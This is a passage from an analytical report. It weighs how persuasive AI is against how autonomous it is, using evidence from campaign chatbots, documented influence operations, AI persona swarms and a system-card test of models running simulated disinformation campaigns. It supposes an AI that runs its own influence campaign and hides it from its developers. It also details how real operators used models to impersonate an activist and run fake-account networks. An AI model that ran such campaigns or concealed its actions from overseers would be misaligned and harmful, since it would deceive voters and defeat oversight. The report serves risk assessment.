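| One person in five replies | 20% | 14 points | 100% | 2.8 points |

The three factors multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but they differ in how far they can rise. If people start near the middle of the scale, the effect per conversation can grow only about three and a half times, to 49 points, before everyone is at 100. The share of the effect that lasts a month could grow 2.6 times, from 39% to 100%. Reach could grow almost sixtyfold, from a response rate of 1.7% to 100%. At 1.7%, even an AI that completely convinced everyone who answered would move the targeted voters by less than one point on average.

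The 0.24-point figure is probably too high for a real campaign. It is based on the assumption that everyone who replies has a conversation like the fourteen-minute ones in the experiments, but Santalucia says only 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. If the full effect applied only to that 10% to 20% and the others were unaffected, the average would be 0.02 to 0.05 points.

Preferences between candidates are also harder to move than opinions on policies. Scientific American quotes David Rand, a researcher on the 2024 presidential election experiment, as saying the AI moved Americans by "a couple of percentage points". If only 1.7% of the people contacted respond, a 2-point shift among them averages out to about 0.03 points across everyone contacted.

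Points on an attitude scale don't measure votes, so a rough estimate in voters is also useful. If one in ten of the 10,000 Wisconsin voters who responded changed their vote as a result, which is a generous guess, that would be 1,000 voters out of the 1.1 million who received texts. That is enough to decide only an extremely close election.

### What the polls can and cannot detect

Tadepalli gives most weight to the overall election results. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, according to Tadepalli, who cites *The Washington Post*.

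Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, independently calculated a similar figure. Democrats beat their polling averages from the final three weeks by 3.5 points on average, and by about 9 points in the Texas and North Carolina Senate races. Turnout seems to have been the main cause. Pollsters had reached a politically representative sample but misjudged who in it would vote, and the models that relied most on past voting did worst. Morris cautions that this analysis cannot rule out every other source of error. For example, Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats may have been less willing to answer surveys.

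Polls are too imprecise to detect an AI effect of 0.24 points, the size calculated above, even in a good year for pollsters. Since 1998 they have typically missed by about 2.8 points in one direction or the other, nearly twelve times that effect.

Timing also weakens the test, because campaigns had already spent almost $80 million on AI ads by early September, and any opinions those ads had changed by mid-October would be in the final polls. The test also assumes that AI persuasion mostly helped one party. That was true of the ads, but Democrats and their allies, including Parsi and the Wisconsin group, used conversational chatbots too. The election result is therefore evidence against a large late swing to the Republicans caused by AI, but we can't tell from it whether AI had a small effect or none.

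### Influence operations

Foreign governments and their contractors have fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations, run from countries including Russia, China and Iran, that used ChatGPT to produce political content. Some of these operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli considers the operations "*hilariously* ineffective".

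OpenAI graded the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. At level 1, the content stays within one community on one platform. At higher levels, it reaches new communities, then the mainstream media, then celebrities who repeat it. At level 6, it provokes a government response or a call for violence. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2, so none had gained a real audience.

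This result is old because it describes operations that used models from 2024 or earlier, before AI had beaten expert persuaders. The scale also measures how widely content spreads, not whether it changes minds. A post seen by millions could score highly even if nobody believed it, while an AI that won over twenty officials in private conversations would score 1.

OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. An attempt to sway millions of people is harder to miss because it needs many accounts or posts, but a handful of private conversations might leave no public trace. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China. Tadepalli's doubt that they changed anyone's mind is plausible, but nobody has measured whether they did.

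### Is attention the real obstacle?

People in experiments have already agreed to listen to the AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks this removes a major obstacle to persuasion. He argues that persuading a willing listener is easy compared with getting someone's attention, and that changing views people already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including for good causes such as helping people quit smoking.

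Cost estimates support this. Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in a study Simon cites, estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI's side of a conversation costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably the cost of finding people who will talk to it. Better or cheaper models would not reduce that cost much.

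The most persuasive format in an experiment may not work best in a campaign. Simon reports that conversations in the *Science* experiments were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model. If 1.7% of people would have a conversation, a written argument would need about 2.5% of people to read it as carefully as the paid participants did to have the same total effect.

Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, rates current AI persuasion between the median human and the median professional. Linch uses "persuasion" in a sense much broader than debating, and the professionals include salespeople, marketers, authors and diplomats, who often have to win attention and build relationships before they can persuade anyone. Linch gives weak real-world effects more weight than experiments, though with "moderate uncertainty", and notes that people understand AI's persuasive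 ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

Linch's estimate therefore combines how persuasive an AI is with how many people it reaches. This makes it useful for judging the AI's present influence, but less useful for predicting what the same model could do with an audience, because a highly persuasive model that reached no one would get a low rating.

The Zurich researchers' secret test of GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView is an exception to the pattern of weak effects. Linch thinks the AI's false identities made the study more realistic as well as unethical, because an AI trying to cause serious harm would probably lie too. But the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, so the AI already had their attention, which fits Simon's account.

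### Too early to tell

Weak effects in 2026 could also mean that campaigns have not yet learned to use AI well. The Republican strategists Javaid interviewed said they were still learning how to use it in ads and had much left to try. Convos, the company that helped build the Wisconsin assistant, launched in 2025 and worked on ten campaigns. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached roughly half that number by the summer, according to NPR. Santalucia said clients often don't disclose their use of AI, because they want to protect their methods and don't know how the public will react. Public examples may therefore understate how many campaigns use it.

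Campaigns will probably get better at choosing audiences and writing opening messages as they gain experience, but other developments could cancel this out. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the recipient is texting a virtual assistant, and voters will receive even more texts if many more campaigns adopt chatbots. Adoption alone is unlikely to raise response rates from 2% to 20%.

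### Assistants that already have an audience

A much larger audience already talks to AI by choice. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter said they used them daily. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that one in five adults in Britain, or more than 10 million people, used an AI chatbot or AI search to find information about a recent round of elections.

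A fifth of the population is about twelve times the share that the text-message chatbot reached. If an assistant moved that fifth by only 1.2 points, its average effect across the population would match that of a text campaign that moved its few respondents by 14 points. If the assistant also moved people by 14 points, the average effect would be 2.8 points, as large as a typical polling error.

Some voters ask AI assistants for advice as well as information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was torn over a mayoral primary and worried about helping a Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival on the city council. Because she had asked for help, Claude did not need to win her attention, and she may have trusted it more than she would a campaign message.

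It is unclear whether assistants are moving opinion in any particular direction. Anchor Change reports that the think tank Demos found misinformation, including invented scandals and wrong election dates, in 34% of AI answers to its questions about three Scottish constituencies. Such errors could mislead many people but would shift an election only if they favoured one side or discouraged one side's voters more than the other's. Detecting a consistent bias would require comparing people who used an assistant with similar people who did not, because users and non-users probably differ in age, education and interest in politics.

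Political campaigns have begun trying to influence what AI assistants tell people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms and often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that shapes these sources can reach voters through chatbots without contacting them directly.

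Simon's argument about attention therefore applies best to an AI that has to approach strangers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers a future AI that could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, and might be impossible to avoid. Such an AI would not need anyone to answer a text. That argument concerns systems much more powerful and widely deployed than today's, and the evidence from 2026 neither supports nor refutes it.

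### Money and companionship

Low response rates are a bigger obstacle for an election campaign, which needs a large share of voters, than for someone seeking money, who needs only enough people to cover the costs. In the fundraising campaign that CMOtech describes, the texts produced 115 contributions, or one for roughly every 600 sent. The companies say that nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors. But 14% of everyone who responded would be about 200 people, so "engaged" must mean something narrower than replying. The campaign also had no control group, so some of the donors might have given anyway. The 14.7-pence lead over professional canvassers in the donation experiment is better evidence of an effect, though it comes from a less natural setting.

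The same arithmetic favours fraud. Suppose a criminal sends a million texts, 1.7% of people reply, and an AI persuades one in every thousand of those who reply to send money. These invented numbers would give 17 victims, which could be profitable even though the average effect on the million people would be negligible. Low response rates are therefore poor protection against fraud, and election results are no guide to how much fraud AI makes possible.

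Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, reach fewer people than a mass texting campaign might, but their users return voluntarily and often tell them private things. The best-measured effect is on the relationship itself. In experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI once were more likely to choose an AI the next time. Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient is a single case, but it shows that conversations with a chatbot can also change what someone thinks about a serious question and lead them to act on it despite the personal consequences.

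## What a sustained influence campaign needs from an AI

Persuasion experiments test one conversation at a time. A sustained influence campaign is an organised effort over weeks or months to change the views or actions of many people. Besides persuading people in conversation, it requires finding an audience, keeping its attention and changing course when something isn't working. Some of this work consists of short tasks repeated many times, which an AI with little autonomy can do. The rest has to stay coherent for weeks, so it requires either people or an AI that can handle long tasks.

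### The jobs in a campaign

Holding thousands of conversations is not a long task under METR's rule that a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Ten thousand conversations of fourteen minutes each would take one person 2,333 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but no conversation depends on any other. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the limited supply of human workers as the historical bottleneck for influence campaigns and scams. Copies of a chatbot remove that bottleneck even if none of them can plan beyond the next few replies.

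| Job | Kind of task | What has to stay coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Mostly short and repeated | The decision about whom the campaign needs |
| Getting access to it | Short and repeated for messages, long for building a trusted outlet | The outlet's reputation |
| Holding conversations | Short and repeated | One conversation |
| Remembering people over weeks | One longer task per person, many at once | Each relationship |
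| Noticing what works and changing course | One long task | The whole campaign |

Choosing an audience is largely a search through many candidates, since a model can sort people or online groups one at a time. Deciding what to search for takes little time, but all the repeated work depends on it. A campaign might do better by winning over undecided voters or by getting loyal supporters to turn out, and it may not learn that it chose wrongly until the votes are in.

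METR measures tasks by how long they would take a human, so a two-month relationship with ten minutes of messaging a day counts as a ten-hour task. That is well below the work-week horizon reported for the best models in late 2026. But that horizon comes mostly from software tasks, where an agent can test its work. In a relationship, a person who has begun to doubt the agent may simply reply less often, and the agent has to work out why. Stored notes can remind a model of the person's job and children, but it still has to judge what to say.

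Repeated tasks also stop being independent if one failure can expose the rest. Suppose a campaign runs a thousand fake accounts and each has a 0.1% chance per week of exposing the network. The network has a 37% chance of staying hidden for one week and a 2% chance of staying hidden for four. Keeping a large network hidden is therefore one long task, even though each post is a short one.

Noticing what works is hard because persuasion is difficult to observe. If one approach moves people 2 points further than another, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a campaign would need about 880 conversations with each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a response rate of 1.7%, that means texting about 52,000 people per approach. If only 39% of the difference remained after a month, detecting it then would take about 5,800 conversations per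 approach. These calculations assume that people rate their opinions before and after each conversation, which voters don't do for a campaign. Clicks and replies are easier to count, but a message can attract both without changing anyone's mind.

### Three cases

In the first case, people run the campaign and an AI writes for it. They choose the aim, judge the results and correct mistakes, so the AI only needs to stay coherent between checks. If a strategist reviews the campaign every Monday, that is at most a week. Even a model that can't plan at all is useful here, though better autonomy makes the campaign cheaper by allowing fewer checks.

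In the second case, a widely used assistant influences people who come to it for other reasons. It already has an audience and may not need a plan. All copies of a model share the same training, so a slight tendency to favour one view would appear in millions of conversations without the copies communicating. A developer could introduce the tendency deliberately, or it could arise by accident, as in the scenario that worries Altman. Either way, the influence depends on how persuasive the model is and how many people use it, and hardly at all on the model's time horizon.

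The third case is an AI that runs a campaign for its own ends. It has to choose targets, obtain accounts and money, judge whether the campaign is working and hide all of this from its developers, with nobody to correct it when it strays from its plan. Only this case depends fully on long-horizon capability. A model that lost track of its plan after a day would fail, however persuasive it was.

### What the documented operations show

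The evidence concerns the first case and comes mainly from AI companies that investigate misuse of their own models. In 2025, Anthropic described a business that used Claude to coordinate more than a hundred social media bot accounts promoting its clients' political narratives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more influence operations. The table summarises five of them.

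| Operation | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Chose the topics, talking points and hashtags |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Turned talking points into scripts, drafted staff contracts and helped assess employees | Planned the campaign and supplied its message |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote headlines and stories in fixed batches | Built the software and chose the political line |
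| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | Helped build tools for profiling constituencies and running about 1,000 fake accounts | Sold the service and set its goals |
| Operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posed as a real activist in live conversations and produced content | Wrote the instructions and approved work through a committee |

The Bangladeshi operation shows how little planning ability an automated campaign can require. One person wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines and three detailed stories at a time, and a second program scheduled the finished videos. Anthropic says the system ran with minimal human oversight and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which amounts to repeating the same short task at least 100 times. Running without supervision is therefore weak evidence of long-horizon ability, because software can restart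 a simple task on a timer indefinitely.

The Iranian case comes closest to using AI to form relationships. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then talked about politics with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people. This goes well beyond writing posts, but Anthropic did not measure whether any contacts changed their minds.

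Several operations kept long-term instructions in files that the model loaded at the start of each session. In one, which Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator wrote a file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. Such a file lets a model that can only handle short tasks on its own contribute to a campaign that lasts for months. However, the model can't learn from the file that the aim was a mistake or that the audience has lost interest. In the Iranian operation, people updated the files over time.

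These cases probably understate what the best models could do. None of the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, except for one case of copying a model's abilities, which had nothing to do with influence. Claude also refused some requests, such as naming real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them. So people may have done some jobs themselves because the model refused, even though it was capable of them. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, which creates a bias in the other direction, since typical misuse may be less sophisticated.

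More automation did not bring a larger audience. Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state media, where the operators already had radio or television audiences.

### Why hacking is further along

AI has taken over more of the work in cyberattacks than in influence operations. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a 2025 operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the attackers had used AI to carry out the attacks, not just for advice (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026, Anthropic had seen groups of agents search for weaknesses, break in and steal data from several victims at once, for hours or days with little human input. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and turned it into money.

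The difference fits other work, where agents do best when they can check their results. One espionage group had agents that monitored whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. An influence campaign has no equivalent test. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted views, but they also let operators set how many artificial views each target should receive, and someone asked for a million on the prime minister's account. An agent that tried to maximise the view count could therefore succeed without reaching any voters.

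### Coordinated AI personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a more advanced kind of operation. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
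- can work across platforms.

None of Anthropic's nine cases clearly meets all five conditions. The Bangladeshi system needed little oversight but produced the same kind of batch each time. The Iranian operation had memory and live conversation, but it also had a committee.

Schroeder and colleagues think people adjust their views more to what others around them seem to believe than to evidence. A swarm could therefore change opinions without winning any arguments, by using hundreds of personas in different communities to create the impression that most people, including those on the other side, already agree. One-to-one experiments can't measure this effect, so their results may be a poor guide to what a swarm could do. But the article is a policy analysis without measurements of its own, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond.

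Its main historical example also gives a reason for doubt. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point to the cost and slow pace of human-run operations, which AI could overcome. But more posts would not have reached people beyond that 1%. To reach them, the personas would have had to win acceptance in new communities, which is closer to building relationships than to writing.

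Not every agent in a swarm needs to be able to plan for months. Schroeder and colleagues expect personas to adapt locally and occasionally synchronise with a central node. In that design, only the central node has to keep track of the whole campaign, and a person could do that. A thousand AI personas that converse competently, directed by one human strategist, would be a large campaign of the first kind. Replacing the strategist with an AI would require long-horizon ability in only one agent.

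Swarms could also be easier to expose than their size suggests. A French advertising agency used Claude for about 70 fake news sites and more than 300 accounts that matched the sites or posted comments. Anthropic connected the sites to a single operator through their shared infrastructure. The sites also once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. More capable agents could vary their timing and wording, so the same clues may not expose them.

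### Simulated campaigns

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a test of whether a model can run a whole campaign. The model works on simulated social media platforms, where it can create accounts, post and track results over several simulated weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, so the model has to adapt. In one scenario it tries to reduce turnout for a candidate, and in the other to inflame social divisions.

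Anthropic tested versions with reduced safety training because the normal versions refused. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. The table gives the median scores out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Model | Reducing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

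Anthropic compares such scores with two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several skilled people. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model was close to the maximum score, so the test could not separate levels of ability near the threshold. Other copies of Claude played the targets, so the test also could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

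The hardest level is also ambiguous because it combines more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign, so a high score doesn't distinguish the ability to do many things in parallel from the ability to stay coherent. Several weeks in a simulation also don't necessarily involve several weeks of human work. To measure long-horizon ability, a test would have to hold the number of personas constant and vary only how much each decision depends on earlier ones.

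Even so, models seem to have improved quickly at the mechanics of a campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that this earlier model needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage a network of personas by itself. That test used 70 success criteria instead of a 32-point score, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The direction is clearer in the September table, where Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor by at least 5 points in both scenarios.

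### Agents that rely on people

Persuasion can also make up for what an agent can't do itself. An agent that can't visit a building or sign a contract might persuade or pay someone to do it. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each of eight but only a 20% chance on each of the other two. It finishes the project about 3% of the time. If hired people do the two hard steps with 90% reliability each, the chance rises to about 54%. A time horizon measured on an agent working alone would not include this gain.

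In the closest case Anthropic has documented, a person directed the AI. An operator who spoke no Arabic, and whose aims matched those of Chinese state security, tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units, in some cases for payment. Claude assessed how approachable the candidates were, drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies and advised the operator during conversations over several days. It refused some other requests, including help with covert interrogation. The case shows that a model can do much of the conversational work of recruiting people, but not that it could decide on its own whom to recruit and why. Anthropic reports no successful recruitment.

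An AI that pays for help may need little persuasive skill, since people routinely do small jobs for strangers. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that a model can also persuade people to act without offering them anything, but the donation cost them at most £1. Someone asked to break the law or betray an employer would have far more reason to refuse, and could report the request.

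Helpers save the agent work but also create some, because it has to explain each job, check the result and remember what it has told each person. This is manageable with two or three one-off errands, but with a dozen helpers who might talk to each other, the agent would have to keep its story consistent for months. Persuasion can therefore make up for missing skills more easily than for a lack of long-term coherence.

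The exception is hiring someone to do the planning. The French agency and the Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform both sold influence as a service, and Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the French agency's work. An agent with money could in principle hire such a firm and leave the strategy to it. The agent would still have to judge whether the firm was any good. The French network published at least 8,913 articles that attracted little visible engagement, and the Malaysian platform's claims of millions of views came from its own dashboards.

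## Whether the two trends can be put on one scale

An AI running its own influence campaign would need both persuasion and autonomy, so it would be useful to know which is further along and which is improving faster. The two are hard to compare because a persuasive effect is an average over people on a scale that stops at 100, while a time horizon is the length of task an agent can handle, which has no upper limit.

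### Why persuasion cannot keep doubling

On version 1.1 of METR's task suite, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is 7.7 doublings in just under three years. In the first two experiments against expert persuaders, AI moved people's attitudes by about 14 points. With a control group near the middle of the scale, the largest possible shift is about 49 points, less than two doublings above 14.

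Autonomy tests have the same ceiling when they count successes on a fixed set of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour as under 5% in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. That is at least three doublings, but a 40% rate can double only once more. METR avoids this ceiling by measuring how long a task a model can complete half the time, and by adding longer tasks as models improve. When it ran short of long tasks in 2026, its estimates became unreliable too.

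### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An **ordinal** scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race. On an **interval** scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because the zero is arbitrary. A doubling time makes sense only on a **ratio** scale, which has a true zero. Weight is one example, since a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

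Ratings of agreement are at least ordinal, since someone whose answer rises from 60 to 70 agrees more than before. Averaging the ratings treats them as an interval scale, on which moving from 20 to 30 is as large a change as moving from 70 to 80, but nobody has shown that these changes are equal. The persuasive effect has a true zero, which is no difference from the control group, but an effect of 14 points is twice as much persuasion as an effect of 7 only if each point represents the same change in agreement.

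Donations are amounts of money, so they are on a ratio scale. Claude raised more than three times as much as the canvassers, but this doesn't mean it was more than three times as skilled.

Time is also a ratio scale, so a 12-hour task takes twice as long as a 6-hour one, but hours give strange results as a measure of ability. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose by about 430 minutes between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. All earlier AI progress, up to Opus 4.5, had raised it by only about 290 minutes. Few people would say that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything that led to Opus 4.5.

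The apparent shape of progress therefore depends on the unit. In METR's equation, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on any given task by a fixed factor. For a curve like Opus 4.6's, the factor is about 1.5, so the same improvement that doubles the horizon raises a 50% chance of success to 60%.

Researchers could make persuasion look exponential in a similar way by reporting how many factual claims a typical persuader would need to match a model's effect. In the expert experiments, each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about 2.6 more points of persuasion. If a model's effect rose by 2.6 points every year, the number of claims needed to match it would double every year. Some of the contrast between a steep autonomy chart and a flat persuasion chart comes from choices of measure like this.

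### Tenfold jumps of unequal size

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI, mainly from which models had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

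The relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The new horizon for some of these models fell outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. The old and new curves were almost the same for the strongest models.

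Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. They also scored each model's ability from its odds of success, without converting the score into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. On this reading, the apparent exponential growth in hours reflects a steady rise in ability.

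The flat stretch lies well below the horizons of current models, but there could be other flat stretches. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of version 1.1, must follow the same straight line. If difficulty hardly changed between 50 and 200 hours, a small improvement could quadruple the horizon. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while models kept improving.

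In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos, and another study with a similar result across many kinds of paid work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for mathematical programming problems using METR's curve and one of a different shape. Both curves gave horizons of similar size and nearly the same ranking of models. The study still treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, because the horizon depends on the problems and on the people used for comparison.

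### Four yardsticks

People usually compare AI capabilities by how fast they grow, how much they gain from extra computing power, how they rank against humans or how well they work in practice. The table compares persuasion and autonomy in all four ways. Every benchmark horizon in it comes from version 1.1 of METR's suite.

| Yardstick | Persuasion | Autonomy | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | Somewhere between no clear growth and 1.6 times | About 7 times | Autonomy |
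| Gain from ten times the compute | 1.6 points | No matching estimate | Unknown |
| Rank among humans | Above every group of experts tested | Below the standard for staff on open-ended office work | Persuasion |
| Real-world version of the task | 14 points shrinks to 0.24 across everyone a campaign texts | 12 hours shrinks to about 51 minutes on a company's own research | Neither |

The estimate of 1.6 times comes from the closest thing to a persuasion trend measured with one instrument. In the third of their *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested four commercial models in the same way. The effect rose from 8.6 points for the oldest, GPT-4o (August 2024), to 11.8 for the newest, GPT-4o (March 2025). That rise, in under eight months, is equivalent to growth by a factor of 1.6 per year, or a doubling every 17 months.

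Growth of 1.6 times a year is probably too high for a long-run rate. The last three models came out within six weeks of each other, so the data effectively cover only two dates. The later expert experiments showed no rise between late 2025 and spring 2026. Even at 1.6 times a year, persuasion would be growing much more slowly than the horizon, though the units of the two rates may not be comparable.

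Only the persuasion trend has a usable estimate of the effect of compute. Among open models with identical post-training, persuasion rose by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.9). METR plots time horizons against release dates, and dividing their growth by the growth in compute would also attribute the gains from better training methods to compute. A fair comparison would require running METR's tasks on models that differ only in size.

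AI is easier to rank against people on persuasion, because both did the same job with the same kind of listener. A 12-hour horizon doesn't show how AI ranks against people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper on horizons, points out that researchers could in theory calculate a horizon for people too, which would allow a direct comparison.

The people METR timed were strong competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tried the task. But METR averages the times of only their successful attempts, while an agent's failures count against it. A typical professional might also fail many of the 12-hour tasks, so an agent that completes half of them could rank higher among professionals than it seems.

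How AI ranks against humans is clearer on messier work. No model that Epoch AI tested on its own office tasks met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, whereas AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation. AI therefore ranks higher against humans at persuasion than at this kind of work, at least when the listeners have agreed to take part.

Both leads look weaker in practice. The persuasive effect shrinks to about a sixtieth of its size when averaged over everyone a campaign texts. The 51-minute autonomy horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates in March 2026 is about a fourteenth of the benchmark horizon of Opus 4.6, though the ratio is rough because Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when someone judges their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

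These reductions do not show that persuasion loses more than autonomy outside the laboratory. The factor of 60 for persuasion comes from how few people reply to campaign texts, and it would be 5 for an assistant that a fifth of the population already uses. A larger audience would not change the factor of 14 for autonomy, which comes from how much harder real research is than benchmark tasks.

### Human labour as a common unit

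Another way to compare the two abilities is by how much expert time an AI saves. In the donation experiment, a canvasser would need about 3.2 conversations to raise as much extra money as Claude raised in one. At ten minutes each, that is 32 minutes of professional work, compared with 12 hours for the software tasks that Opus 4.6 completed with a 50% success rate.

This comparison measures both abilities in hours, but the hours mean different things. Several canvassers could each talk to a different person at the same time, so METR would count their work as a ten-minute task done about three times. The 12-hour software tasks are harder to divide among people.

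A better test would give human persuaders more time with the same listener. If debaters needed an hour to produce the effect that an AI produced in fourteen minutes, the AI's conversation would be equivalent to an hour of expert work. But the debaters' effect might level off before it reached the AI's, in which case no amount of human time would match it. Software tasks that nobody can complete raise a similar problem.

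### Composite indices

A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score, which removes the need to choose a unit. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI's score is harder to interpret because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time.

A single score works best when models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything else. Persuasion fits this pattern poorly because larger or newer models have sometimes been less persuasive than smaller or older ones.

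An index also hides which capability arrives first, because that depends on the difference between the two scores, which an average discards. Suppose, with invented scores, that autonomy rises from 20 to 80 while persuasion rises from 70 to 72. With equal weights, the index rises from 45 to 76. If persuasion has 90% of the weight, it rises from 65 to about 73. Neither version shows that persuasion started well ahead and finished behind.

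### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The main official report that covers both capabilities treats them separately. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the Trends Report brings together two years of government-led testing and identifies major trends in areas that include autonomous behaviour and human influence. Of the two, however, the report shows a trend over time only for autonomy. The persuasion chart plots the effect against the compute used to train a model, and it includes no human persuaders. The opening chart, which summarises progress in the main areas, omits persuasion.

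The evidence on autonomy is much more detailed:

- The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The UK AI Security Institute puts the doubling time at eight months or less.
- Success on simplified tests of self-replication, such as buying computing power and copying a model onto it, rose from under 5% to about 60% between 2023 and 2025.

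The eight-month figure is compatible with METR's 131-day doubling time because it comes from different tasks, and experts estimated how long those tasks take people. The charts show the best result so far at each date, so their lines can never fall. A persuasion chart drawn this way would rise whenever one model set a record, even if most new models were less persuasive than the old ones.

The Trends Report overstates one result on persuasion. It describes persuasiveness as increasing with scale among both open and commercial models, but in the underlying research, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable increase among models post-trained by their developers, which are the ones most people use.

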